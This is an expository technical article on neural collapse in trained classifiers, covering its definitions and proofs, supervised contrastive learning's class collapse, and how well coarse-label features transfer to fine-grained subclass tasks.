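# Neural collapse, class collapse and fine-grained transfer from coarse labels

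## What neural collapse is and why training on class labels produces it

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that classify inputs. Just before its final layer, such a network represents each input as a long list of numbers. As training continues, the lists for all training examples of one class converge towards a single list, while the lists for different classes move apart until every pair of classes is equally distant. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described and named the pattern in 2020, and researchers have since published many theoretical papers trying to explain it.

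Neural collapse matters in practice because most people don't train a large network from scratch. They take one already trained on one set of labels and adapt it to another. If the first labels were broad and the new ones are narrow, collapse may already have removed the differences the new task depends on, though researchers disagree about whether it does.

Suppose a company trains a network to sort customers' photographs into "dog", "cat" and "horse", and a kennel club later wants to use the same network to tell beagles from whippets. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns a photograph $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, called the photograph's features. The final layer is a linear classifier with a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes the score $w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$ for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest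 score.

The company's training run is the pretraining, and the kennel club's breed recognition is the downstream task. "Dog" is a coarse class, and "beagle" and "whippet" are subclasses, finer categories that lie wholly inside it. Label granularity means how finely a set of labels divides the data. Researchers usually give it as a number of classes, which is three for the company and would be perhaps a few hundred if its staff had labelled every breed. The kennel club is attempting coarse-to-fine transfer, which means using features from pretraining on coarse classes to tell subclasses apart.

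The club can do this in two ways. With a linear probe, it freezes the backbone and trains only a new linear classifier on the existing features, using breed labels. The probe's accuracy measures how much breed information a linear classifier can read from those features. With fine-tuning, the club keeps training the whole network on breed labels, so the backbone can also change and may recover distinctions that pretraining lost. The probe is therefore the stricter test of what pretraining preserved. In the extreme case, which researchers call class collapse, every dog has the same feature vector, so any classifier on the frozen backbone must predict the same breed for every dog.

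### The discovery

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. The network first converts its scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The loss on an example of class $c$ is then minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class:

$$\ell_c(z) = \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}\Big) - z_c .$$

If a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, its prediction is correct, but its loss is about 0.51 and keeps falling as the probability rises towards 1. Engineers can therefore keep training a network long after it stops making mistakes on its training examples, and they often do. The period that begins when training error reaches zero is called the terminal phase of training.

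Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the features during that phase. They trained image networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's thousand categories of photographs. They gave every class the same number of training images, which meant cutting ImageNet to 600 per class. Training ran for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the run with the best final test error, training 480 networks in total. At intervals during training, they computed the means and covariances of the training images' features. They left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that engineers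 normally apply to training images. Without it, a network can more easily fit its training set exactly.

Four regularities emerged, which the field knows as NC1 to NC4. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the features of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the mean of that class's features, and $\mu_G$ for the mean over all classes. Two matrices then describe the scatter:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top}.$$

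The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures how far features are from their class mean, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures how far the class means are from the global mean. Their sum is the total covariance of the features.

NC1, variability collapse, is the statement that $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero: all training dogs end up at the mean dog. Papyan and colleagues tracked it with the ratio

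$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$. (An ordinary inverse does not exist when there are more features than classes, because $C$ class means differ in at most $C-1$ directions.) The ratio compares noise with signal. Take two classes and a single feature, with dogs averaging $+1$ and cats $-1$, so that the between-class variance is 1. If the variance inside each class is 0.04, the ratio is 0.02; if further training cuts that variance to 0.0004, the ratio drops to 0.0002.

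This ratio can fall either because the classes shrink or because their means move apart. It also counts scatter only along the directions in which the class means differ. A ResNet with 512 features and ten classes has at most nine such directions, so variation among dogs along the other 503 is not counted. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) instead uses $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which counts every direction. A low value of this second ratio is therefore stronger evidence that the differences between beagles and whippets have disappeared.

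NC2 concerns the class means. After subtraction of the global mean they approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \;\to\; -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The resulting figure is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short, which consists of $C$ vectors of equal length with the same, largest possible angle between every pair. For two classes the vectors point in opposite directions. For three they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and the cosine is $-1/2$. For four they point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, about 109.5 degrees apart. With ten classes the angle is about 96.4 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely more than 90. In general the cosine is $-1/(C-1)$, which is the lowest value possible. If unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_C$ have the same cosine $t$ between every pair,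 the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)t$. This cannot be negative, so $t$ cannot be less than $-1/(C-1)$.

In NC3, called self-duality, the final layer's weight vector $w_c for each class converges to that class's centred mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$, up to a scale factor shared by all classes. In NC4, the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features. Papyan and colleagues also proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final layer is the best one for its features, either in squared error or as the classifier with the widest margin between classes. An explanation of neural collapse therefore needs to show why features shrink to their class means (NC1) and why those means form a simplex (NC2).

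In these 2020 measurements, the collapse continued well after training error had reached zero. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions include two of the three networks on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where the ResNet's accuracy fell from 65.41 to 64.45 per cent and the DenseNet's from 65.04 to 62.38. Papyan and colleagues concluded that the collapsed geometry improves generalisation, but their results on the smaller datasets support this better than their ImageNet results do. The tests covered only the classes on which the networks had trained, so they don't answer the kennel club's question.

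NC1 also describes training examples, whereas the club would be bringing new photographs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed the collapse on training data but reported that it did not occur on test images, for instance with a ResNet18 on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. The discoverers of neural collapse said in an interview for AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that test features also collapse, but much more slowly. On either account, a network that gives almost identical features to the dog photographs it was trained on may still give noticeably different features to new ones.

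### Why features shrink to their class means

A proof about a real network has to deal with many layers of weights that interact nonlinearly. Within months of the discovery, several groups avoided this difficulty by studying a simplified model. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed the unconstrained features model, and *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced almost the same construction under another name. The model discards the backbone and treats the feature vector of each training example as a free variable, optimised jointly with the final linear layer. The justification is that modern networks have so many parameters that they can produce practically any output on their training examples, so the backbone should be able to produce whatever features suit the last layer best.

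Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, wrote the model in the form closest to ordinary training. With $n$ examples in each of $C$ classes and $N = nC$, the task is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c(Wh_{i,c}+b)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\|h_{i,c}\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

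over the classifier weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and all the feature vectors. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The others stand in for weight decay, the routine practice of adding a penalty on large weights. Real weight decay acts on the backbone's weights and has no direct hold on the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that small weights keep features small anyway as long as inputs are bounded, and they trained a ResNet18 both ways to check. The collapse looked much the same. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.92 per cent with the penalty on features and 78.42 with the usual one, both from 2021 runs without augmentation that were never meant to compete on accuracy.

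NC1 has a short proof in this model. We fix $W$ and $b$ and compare any arrangement of one class's features with the arrangement that puts them all at their mean $\mu_c$.

The loss cannot be higher at the mean, because cross-entropy is convex: its graph curves upwards or runs straight, but never bends down. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, verify this by computing the curvature of $\ell_c$ in an arbitrary direction $a = (a_1, \dots, a_C)$ in the space of scores. It comes to

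$$\sum_j p_j a_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j a_j\Big)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$. This is the variance of the numbers $a_j$ under those probabilities, and a variance is never negative. The scores $Wh+b$ depend on the features in a straight-line fashion, so the loss is convex in the features too. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. Hence

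$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_c(Wh_{i,c}+b)\;\ge\;\ell_c(W\mu_c+b).$$

The penalty on the features, for its part, strictly falls. For any set of vectors,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|h_{i,c}\|^2=\|\mu_c\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2,$$

and moving every vector to the mean removes the last term, which is positive unless the vectors already coincide. An arrangement with any variation left inside a class is therefore never optimal, since somebody could always improve it by collapsing that class. The same replacement works for every class in turn, whatever the number of examples in it.

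For example, suppose features have two coordinates, with every beagle at $(3, 1)$, every whippet at $(3, -1)$, and equal numbers of each. Suppose also that the classifier uses only the first coordinate to recognise a dog. Each vector has squared length 10. If all the dogs move to their mean, $(3, 0)$, their scores do not change, so the loss is unchanged, but the squared length drops to 9. The second coordinate was the only difference between the two breeds. It added one unit of penalty per example without helping to classify animals as dogs, cats or horses.

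In this example the collapse comes entirely from the penalty, since cross-entropy alone would leave the beagle–whippet coordinate at whatever value it had. In general, such a coordinate collapses only with weight decay or something else that penalizes long feature vectors. With more features than classes, a linear classifier gives identical scores to many different feature vectors, so collapse of the scores is a weaker result than collapse of the features, as E and Wojtowytsch note. They obtain collapse of the features by assuming a limit on the features' length.

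The choice of cross-entropy, however, hardly matters. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) gives the same two-part argument for squared-error loss and for any way of writing class labels as vectors. The paper explains that examples do not affect one another in the model, so the feature vector that is best for one example of a class is also best for every other example of that class.

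### Why the means form a simplex

Once every class has shrunk to a point, only $C$ feature vectors and $C$ weight vectors remain to be placed. E and Wojtowytsch work backwards from the scores. Consider the score vector $z$ for a dog, and allow it a length of at most $R$. The loss depends on the "cat" and "horse" scores in the same way, and by convexity evening them out cannot hurt, so at the optimum the wrong scores are equal. Adding one constant to all the scores changes no probability, which makes any length spent on a common offset a waste, and so the best scores sum to zero. These two conditions, together with the length limit, fix the solution:

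$$z_c = R\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{C}}, \qquad z_j = -\frac{R}{\sqrt{C(C-1)}}\quad (j\neq c).$$

With three classes and $R=1$, the scores are about $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$ for a dog, $(-0.41, 0.82, -0.41)$ for a cat and $(-0.41, -0.41, 0.82)$ for a horse. The cosine between any two of these vectors is $-1/2$, so the angle between them is 120 degrees.

These optimal scores also determine how the class means are arranged, provided the sizes of the features and weights are limited. E and Wojtowytsch limit the features to length $R$ and do not allow the final layer to stretch any vector. Under those limits, the network can reach the optimal scores only if the final layer preserves the lengths of the class means and the angles between them, so the means themselves must form a simplex. Zhu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the penalised objective above. If there are at least as many features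 as classes, and all classes are the same size, every global minimum is a simplex in which each feature vector is a fixed multiple of its class's weight vector, so NC1, NC2 and NC3 all hold.

Papyan and colleagues had offered a different derivation in 2020, using the theory of communication over noisy channels. They treated the class means as code words, added a little random noise, and asked which code words of bounded length a receiver would confuse least often as the noise vanishes. The answer is the simplex, up to rotation. Their argument assumes that within-class variation has nearly disappeared, so it explains NC2 but not NC1.

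Equal class sizes matter for the simplex, though the proof of NC1 did not use them. Fang and colleagues studied the case in which some classes have many more examples than others. The model predicts that, above a certain ratio of large to small class sizes, the weight vectors of all the small classes merge into one, so the final layer can no longer distinguish those classes. Although the model leaves out nearly the whole network, they found this "minority collapse" at close to the predicted ratio in a VGG network trained on unbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10, with seven large classes and three small ones.

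Zhu and colleagues showed that, when features have more dimensions than there are classes, every point where the gradient of their objective vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle from which some direction leads further down. Ordinary gradient methods escape such saddles, so training should reach a global minimum. The team inferred that the choice of optimiser should not matter, and trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS. The features collapsed under all three, though test accuracy differed noticeably. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) disputes their inference. The theorem would still hold, because it treats the features as free variables. Any difference among optimisers would have to come from the backbone, which the theorem leaves out.

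### What the model leaves out

The objective does not include the photograph $x$. Kothapalli (2022) writes in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, that the model disconnects the features from all earlier layers and from the input. Fang and colleagues reply that the data do enter through the limit on the size of the features, but this limit is a single number for the whole dataset. The model does not encode that two beagles resemble each other more than a beagle resembles a whippet.

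This is the central limitation for coarse-to-fine transfer. The proof that dogs collapse to a point would be unchanged if "dog" were a label for an arbitrary set of photographs. Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training networks of various widths. The networks wide enough to memorise the random labels also collapsed. A sufficiently large network can therefore map images with nothing in common to a single point, so the free-variable assumption is reasonable for such networks. The distances between classes don't depend on what the images show either. At the model's optimum, a network trained on "beagle", "whippet" and "lorry" would place the two breeds as far from each other as either is from the lorry.

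Outputs within a class may not converge to the same value when the backbone cannot move each example independently. E and Wojtowytsch give small examples that they can solve exactly. In one, the inputs are three points on a line, at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The two outer points share a label, the middle one has the other label, and the classifier is a network with one hidden layer of three units, started from a particular configuration. Gradient descent classifies all three correctly, but the outputs at the outer points converge to the same value only if the point at $1$ has exactly twice the weight in the data of the point at $-1$. The outer points can be read as two subclasses of one coarse class, whose outputs stay apart for almost every mixture of the two, even though the network could map both to the same value. In another example, the two classes occupy the intervals from $-2$ to $-1$ and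 from $1$ to $2$, and gradient descent on a very wide one-hidden-layer network tends towards a function that is expected to vary within each interval.

These networks are tiny or shallow, and E and Wojtowytsch present them as caveats about when the simple picture holds. They are still relevant in practice because the last two layers of a deep network form a shallow network. If the features two layers before the output are badly arranged, the final features may not collapse.

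### Proofs for whole networks

Theorists have since tried to include the backbone in their analysis. According to the survey in Súkeník and colleagues' 2025 paper, the earlier results either cover networks of at most three layers or rest on strong assumptions, for example about the structure of the network's gradients. One analysis of two-layer networks, based on kernel methods, found that collapse is rather restricted in that setting. The furthest-reaching of the earlier proofs is in *Wide neural networks trained with weight decay provably exhibit neural collapse* (2025), by Jacot, Súkeník, Wang and Mondelli. It shows that NC1 emerges in wide networks if at least the last two layers are linear, and that NC2 and NC3 require more linear layers. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies training dynamics in shallow networks on a restricted class of well-separated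 data.

Súkeník and colleagues studied architectures used in practice: ResNets and transformers (the design behind language models and many current image models) with layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed length. They assumed that classes are balanced, that the weights are penalised, and that identical training inputs never have different labels. Under these conditions, every global optimum of a sufficiently deep network is approximately collapsed, for both cross-entropy and squared error. The bound on the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of blocks, so quadrupling the depth about halves it.

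This happens because each block in these architectures adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so many small corrections can produce a large change. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with a single number. Suppose $L$ blocks must turn 1 into $e^a$, and each block multiplies by $1+x$. For large $L$, $x = a/L$ works, since $(1+a/L)^L$ approaches $e^a$. The penalty is the sum of squared weights, $L\cdot(a/L)^2 = a^2/L$, which vanishes as $L$ grows. In a very deep network, the backbone can therefore move features anywhere with almost no penalty, and only the final layer's penalty remains. The training problem becomes the unconstrained features model, with the fixed feature length in place of the penalty on features. This result is the first rigorous justification of that model for such architectures.

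The theorem holds at a constant penalty strength for blocks with one layer of weights, but the feed-forward part of a standard transformer block has two. With two layers, each correction is a product of two weights, so the multiplier becomes $1+x^2$, the necessary weight is $\sqrt{a/L}$, and the total penalty stays at $a$ however deep the network is. To cover such blocks, Súkeník and colleagues had to let the backbone's penalty strength go to zero as depth increases, while holding the final layer's fixed. They also give a dataset on which a constant penalty prevents full collapse. How collapsed the optimum is with two-layer blocks and a constant penalty, the more realistic case, remains an open problem. The result also does not apply to language model pretraining, where one context can have many correct continuations and collapse is not the expected optimum.

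A result about global optima also doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them. Súkeník and colleagues tested this by training networks of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. All measures of collapse improved with depth, as the theory predicts. The setup was very different from large-model pretraining, though, because the networks were only 64 units wide and trained for 5,000 passes through the data, more than ten times as many as Papyan and colleagues used.

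To show that deep networks can reach the collapsed optimum, Súkeník and colleagues construct a network whose blocks are divided into as many groups as there are training examples. Each group moves one example along its own path to its target and leaves the rest in place. If beagles and whippets are both labeled "dog", they reach the same point one example at a time, and in the limit of infinite depth their initial similarity makes no difference. At any finite depth, however, these paths add to the loss. Solutions with lower loss will tend to move similar inputs together, and the variation that remains within "dog" can then still distinguish the breeds.

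## The case that collapse discards what fine-grained tasks need

Variation left inside a coarse class can help with a fine-grained task only if training stops short of full collapse. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, therefore treat collapse as a defect to repair. They argue that features at the collapsed optimum no longer contain the differences between subclasses, so they must transfer poorly to any task that depends on those differences. Their argument concerns the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, had proved that this loss reaches its minimum only when every class has collapsed.

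### The SupCon loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced SupCon as an alternative to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy compares each photograph with a set of class weights, whereas SupCon compares photographs with one another. The training software takes a batch of photographs and makes two randomly altered copies of each. The network turns copy $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1, so the product $z_i \cdot z_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they coincide and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. The loss is

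$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)} .$$

Each copy $i$ serves as the anchor once. $P(i)$ contains all the other copies in the batch with the anchor's label, and $|P(i)|$ is their number. The sum in the denominator covers the whole batch except the anchor. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, often 0.1, and lowering it magnifies small differences in cosine. Like the probabilities in cross-entropy, the fraction is the chance of drawing $p$ if we draw a partner for the anchor at random and favour nearby vectors. The loss is lowest when the copies in $P(i)$ have equal probabilities that sum to 1.

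The same formula becomes InfoNCE, which needs no labels, if $P(i)$ contains only the other copy of the anchor's photograph. InfoNCE pushes the features of two beagle photographs apart, just as it does for a beagle and a lorry. Its ideal solution spreads features evenly over the sphere, while SupCon gathers each class together.

Khosla and colleagues had good reason to pull images of the same class together. In 2020, they trained a large ResNet contrastively, froze the backbone and fitted a linear classifier, reaching 81.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best result then reported for that architecture. Both stages used the same classes, so losing the differences between subclasses would not have lowered the score.

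A small batch shows how SupCon acts on those differences. It has three dogs, three cats and three horses, one copy of each, with $\tau = 0.1$ and 120 degrees between the species. The anchor is a beagle, and the other two dogs are a beagle and a whippet. If all three dogs coincide, each of the other two has a probability of one half, and the anchor's loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the whippet is instead about 26 degrees from the beagles, so that its cosine with them is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.73 for the beagle and 0.27 for the whippet, and the loss rises to 0.81. The cats and horses contribute practically nothing in either case, so the increase comes from the difference between the whippet and the beagle, even though the network already separates both easily from the other species.

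Under cross-entropy, only the penalty on long vectors removes a coordinate that just distinguishes beagles from whippets. SupCon compares whole vectors, so the same coordinate raises the loss itself. SupCon can therefore push a network toward collapse even without weight decay.

### Why the minimum is a simplex

Graf and colleagues assume that the backbone can place each training image anywhere on the sphere, the same simplification as in the unconstrained features model. They also assume that all classes are the same size and that the sphere has enough dimensions for a simplex. Even with these assumptions, the proof is harder than for cross-entropy, because no arrangement is best for every batch and all possible batches have to be considered together. For example, a batch with only dogs and cats has its lowest loss when the two species sit at opposite points of the sphere, but then no point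 is as far from both species as they are from each other, so horses can't be placed at an equal distance.

It begins with one anchor in a batch of $b$ vectors, $l$ of which belong to the anchor's class. Let $s$ be the anchor's average cosine with its classmates, and $r$ its average cosine with the members of other classes. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the anchor's loss is at least

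$$\log\big(l-1+(b-l)\,e^{(r-s)/\tau}\big).$$

The loss equals this bound only if the anchor is equally close to all other images in its class and equally far from all images in other classes. The bound is convex in $r-s$, so a second use of Jensen's inequality replaces the separate values of $r-s$ with their average over all classes and all batches with the same $l$. Because the classes are balanced, every pair of images from different classes has the same weight in that average.

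We still need to find how small the average of $r-s$ can be. The average of $s$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all members of each class coincide. To bound the average of $r$, we again use the fact that the squared length of a sum of vectors, here all $N$ training vectors, cannot be negative. Of the $N^2$ ordered pairs of vectors, $N^2/C$ are same-class pairs, and each contributes at most 1. The other $N^2(C-1)/C$ pairs must then total at least $-N^2/C$, so their average is at least $-1/(C-1)$, which is the cosine between the corners of a simplex.

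Putting every class at one corner of a simplex attains both limits at once, which gives

$$r-s\;\ge\;-\frac{1}{C-1}-1=-\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

No other arrangement attains the minimum. Equality in the bound on $r$ requires all points in a class to coincide, so spread within the "dog" class limits how far dogs can be from cats and horses on average. At the optimum, keeping the breeds apart would not improve the separation of species.

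Chen and colleagues use a variant of SupCon that leaves the anchor's classmates, except the positive being compared, out of the denominator. They show that with two classes and very many examples, this loss splits into an attraction term, which is lowest when the embeddings of classmates coincide, and a repulsion term, which is lowest when the two classes lie at opposite points. The collapsed arrangement minimizes both terms.

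The assumption of equal class sizes matters for SupCon too. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) reports that with two unequal classes, SupCon performs worse than cross-entropy even at moderate imbalance. At high imbalance, all features concentrate in a small region of the sphere, which makes even the coarse classes hard to separate.

Graf and colleagues also checked how closely a real network approaches the minimum by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps. Its average SupCon loss was 824.73 per batch, against a theoretical minimum of 824.49. (The minimum is far from zero because an anchor with $l-1$ other examples of its class in the batch has a loss of at least $\log(l-1)$.) On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training features were closer to their class means with SupCon than with cross-entropy, and the class means were closer to a simplex.

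In another experiment, they replaced growing fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and counted the steps until training error reached zero. With cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the fraction replaced. With SupCon it grew faster, and beyond 80 per cent the network never reached zero error within the allotted steps. Evidently, a ResNet-18 trained with SupCon cannot arrange the images' representations freely, at least not in that time. Images that look different may therefore be hard to map to the same point even when they share a label.

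Graf and colleagues' theorem also leaves out the projection head, a small extra network that Khosla and colleagues use during training. They pass the features through the head, compute the loss on its output, and discard it afterward. In the usual procedure, the theorem therefore applies to the head's output, while the kennel club would use the features that enter the head.

### The ceiling under complete collapse

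Suppose collapse is complete for new photographs as well as training ones, so that no classifier on the frozen features can tell one dog from another. A classifier that answers "beagle" for every dog is right only about the beagles. Choosing a breed at random for each dog does no better than always naming the most common breed.

The best possible accuracy therefore comes from naming the commonest subclass in each coarse class. If $P(s)$ is the share of subclass $s$ in the test data, the ceiling is

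$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ \max_{s \text{ in } c} P(s).$$

When all $M$ subclasses are equally common, each coarse class contributes $1/M$, and the ceiling is $C/M$. This holds even if some coarse classes contain more subclasses than others. In Chen and colleagues' coarse version of CIFAR-10, the labels are "animal", with six subclasses, and "vehicle", with four. A classifier that answers "dog" for every animal and "truck" for every vehicle gets two of the ten equally common subclasses right, so its accuracy is 20 per cent.

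The same calculation gives a ceiling of 20 per cent for CIFAR-100, which has 100 subclasses in 20 coarse classes, and for MNIST if the coarse labels separate the digits below five from the rest. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 subclasses in 67 coarse classes, the ceiling is 33.5 per cent. Random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 per cent on TinyImageNet. Collapsed features do better because they narrow the choice to one coarse class, but they don't help choose a subclass within it.

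### From training photographs to new ones

The ceiling depends on new photographs collapsing too, but Graf and colleagues' theorem covers only the training set. Chen and colleagues try to cover new photographs with their Theorem 1. In its setting, "dog" contains exactly two breeds, beagle and whippet, and a SupCon backbone has collapsed completely on the training photographs. The club gathers labelled photographs of both breeds, averages the features of each breed, and uses the two averages as weight vectors $W_b$ and $W_w$. For a new dog with features $f$, the classifier turns the scores $f\cdot W_b$ and $f\cdot W_w$ into probabilities.

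In the theorem, a prediction counts as an error unless the right breed's probability is at least $\gamma$ times the wrong one's, for some chosen $\gamma$ above 1, so the right breed's score must be higher by at least $\log\gamma$. Since $f$ has length 1, the difference between the scores cannot exceed the distance between $W_b$ and $W_w$. The two breeds' average features coincide on the training set, and with enough training photographs they must nearly coincide for new dogs too. With enough labelled photographs, the club's averages are close to those for all dogs of each breed. The two weight vectors are then almost the same, so the difference in scores stays below $\log\gamma$ and the error approaches 1, its maximum.

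Under exact collapse, $W_b$ equals $W_w$, so each breed has a probability of one half. The ratio is 1, which is less than $\gamma$, so every photograph counts as an error even though guessing would be right half the time. An error of 1 therefore does not mean that the classifier gets every dog wrong. Chen and colleagues say the model favours the incorrect subclass, but their bound does not imply this. A classifier that got every dog wrong would contain all the information the club needs, because the club could swap its answers.

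The margin also makes some correct answers count as errors. If $\gamma$ is 1.1 and the classifier gives a beagle a 0.52 probability of being a beagle, the ratio is about 1.08, which is below $\gamma$, so the correct answer counts as an error. Training a linear probe in the usual way can avoid this problem by increasing the weights, which magnifies a small but consistent difference between the breeds. The averaged weights in the theorem cannot grow in this way.

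The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. The theorem requires $\log\gamma$ to be at least eight times the Rademacher complexity of the family of networks, which measures how well the family can fit random signs. But when all features have length 1, no two scores can differ by more than 2, so for $\log\gamma$ above 2 every backbone has an error of 1, collapsed or not. The theorem is therefore informative about SupCon only if the complexity is below one quarter. A family that can place any image anywhere, as Graf and colleagues assume, is far too flexible to meet this limit.

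The theorem's lower bound on the error is also uninformative for datasets of ordinary size. With 128 features, $\log\gamma = 2$ and a complexity of zero, the bound is positive only with more than 700,000 training images per subclass, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) also reports that minimising the supervised contrastive loss does not necessarily lead to class collapse. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much subclass information real features lose.

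### The coarse-to-fine experiment

Chen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, with 128 features, on each dataset's coarse labels for 600 epochs. They then froze it and fitted a linear probe on the fine labels. The table compares the probes' accuracy with the ceilings, both in per cent. The networks were small even for 2022, so the differences between losses matter more than the absolute scores.

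| Dataset | Coarse classes | Subclasses | Ceiling under complete collapse | SupCon | InfoNCE | Cross-entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 20.0 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20.0 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 54.2 |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 20.0 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 33.5 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 44.4 |

SupCon trails InfoNCE on all four datasets, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 25.8 points. Coarse-class recognition cannot explain it, because networks trained with the two losses distinguished animals from vehicles with similar accuracy (96.5 and 97.7 per cent). The SupCon network had mainly lost information about which animal or vehicle a picture showed.

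Chen and colleagues trained every network in this experiment with a cross-entropy classifier on the coarse labels alongside its contrastive loss. So even the networks in the InfoNCE column used coarse labels, though InfoNCE itself uses none. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of pulling together all images with the same coarse label instead of only copies of one image. It doesn't compare training with coarse labels to training without them.

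The cross-entropy column supports the same reading for CIFAR-10. Coarse labels with cross-entropy alone gave 71.1 per cent, and adding SupCon lowered this by 19.3 points. Chen and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their cross-entropy loss included no explicit penalty on unneeded coordinates, while SupCon acts on them directly. The other datasets show no comparable drop. SupCon scored about two points higher than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and half a point lower on TinyImageNet. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds close to the kennel club's problem, the two were practically equal at 15.0 and 14.9.

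The SupCon scores are also well above the ceilings. No classifier could reach 51.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, or 95.4 on MNIST, from features that revealed only the coarse class, so the collapse in these networks was partial. On CIFAR-10, SupCon scored 31.8 points above the ceiling and InfoNCE 57.6, so SupCon kept a little over half of InfoNCE's advantage over a fully collapsed network. On the other three datasets it kept about nine-tenths or more. The one-point gap on TinyImageNet is weak evidence, particularly since Chen and colleagues seem to have pretrained only one network per loss and dataset and used their five random seeds for the probes.

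They also built an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, in which the five subclasses of each coarse class have 500, 250, 100, 50 and 50 training images. On this version, SupCon reached 49.8 per cent and InfoNCE 56.4. These scores are harder to compare with a ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the proportions of the test set. It would still be 20 per cent on a balanced test set, but 52.6 per cent on one with the training proportions, where naming the largest subclass every time would be right in 500 cases out of 950.

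### Why fewer coarse classes make it worse

Chen and colleagues attribute the large drop on CIFAR-10 to its having only two coarse classes, against 20 for CIFAR-100, because a network reaches class collapse more easily with fewer classes. They do not derive this claim, but the loss function suggests a mechanism. In a batch of 128 images, an anchor has about 63 other images from its class if there are two equal classes, and about five if there are 20. With two classes, the loss function therefore pushes each image's embedding to coincide with those of many more images, including members of every subclass of its class.

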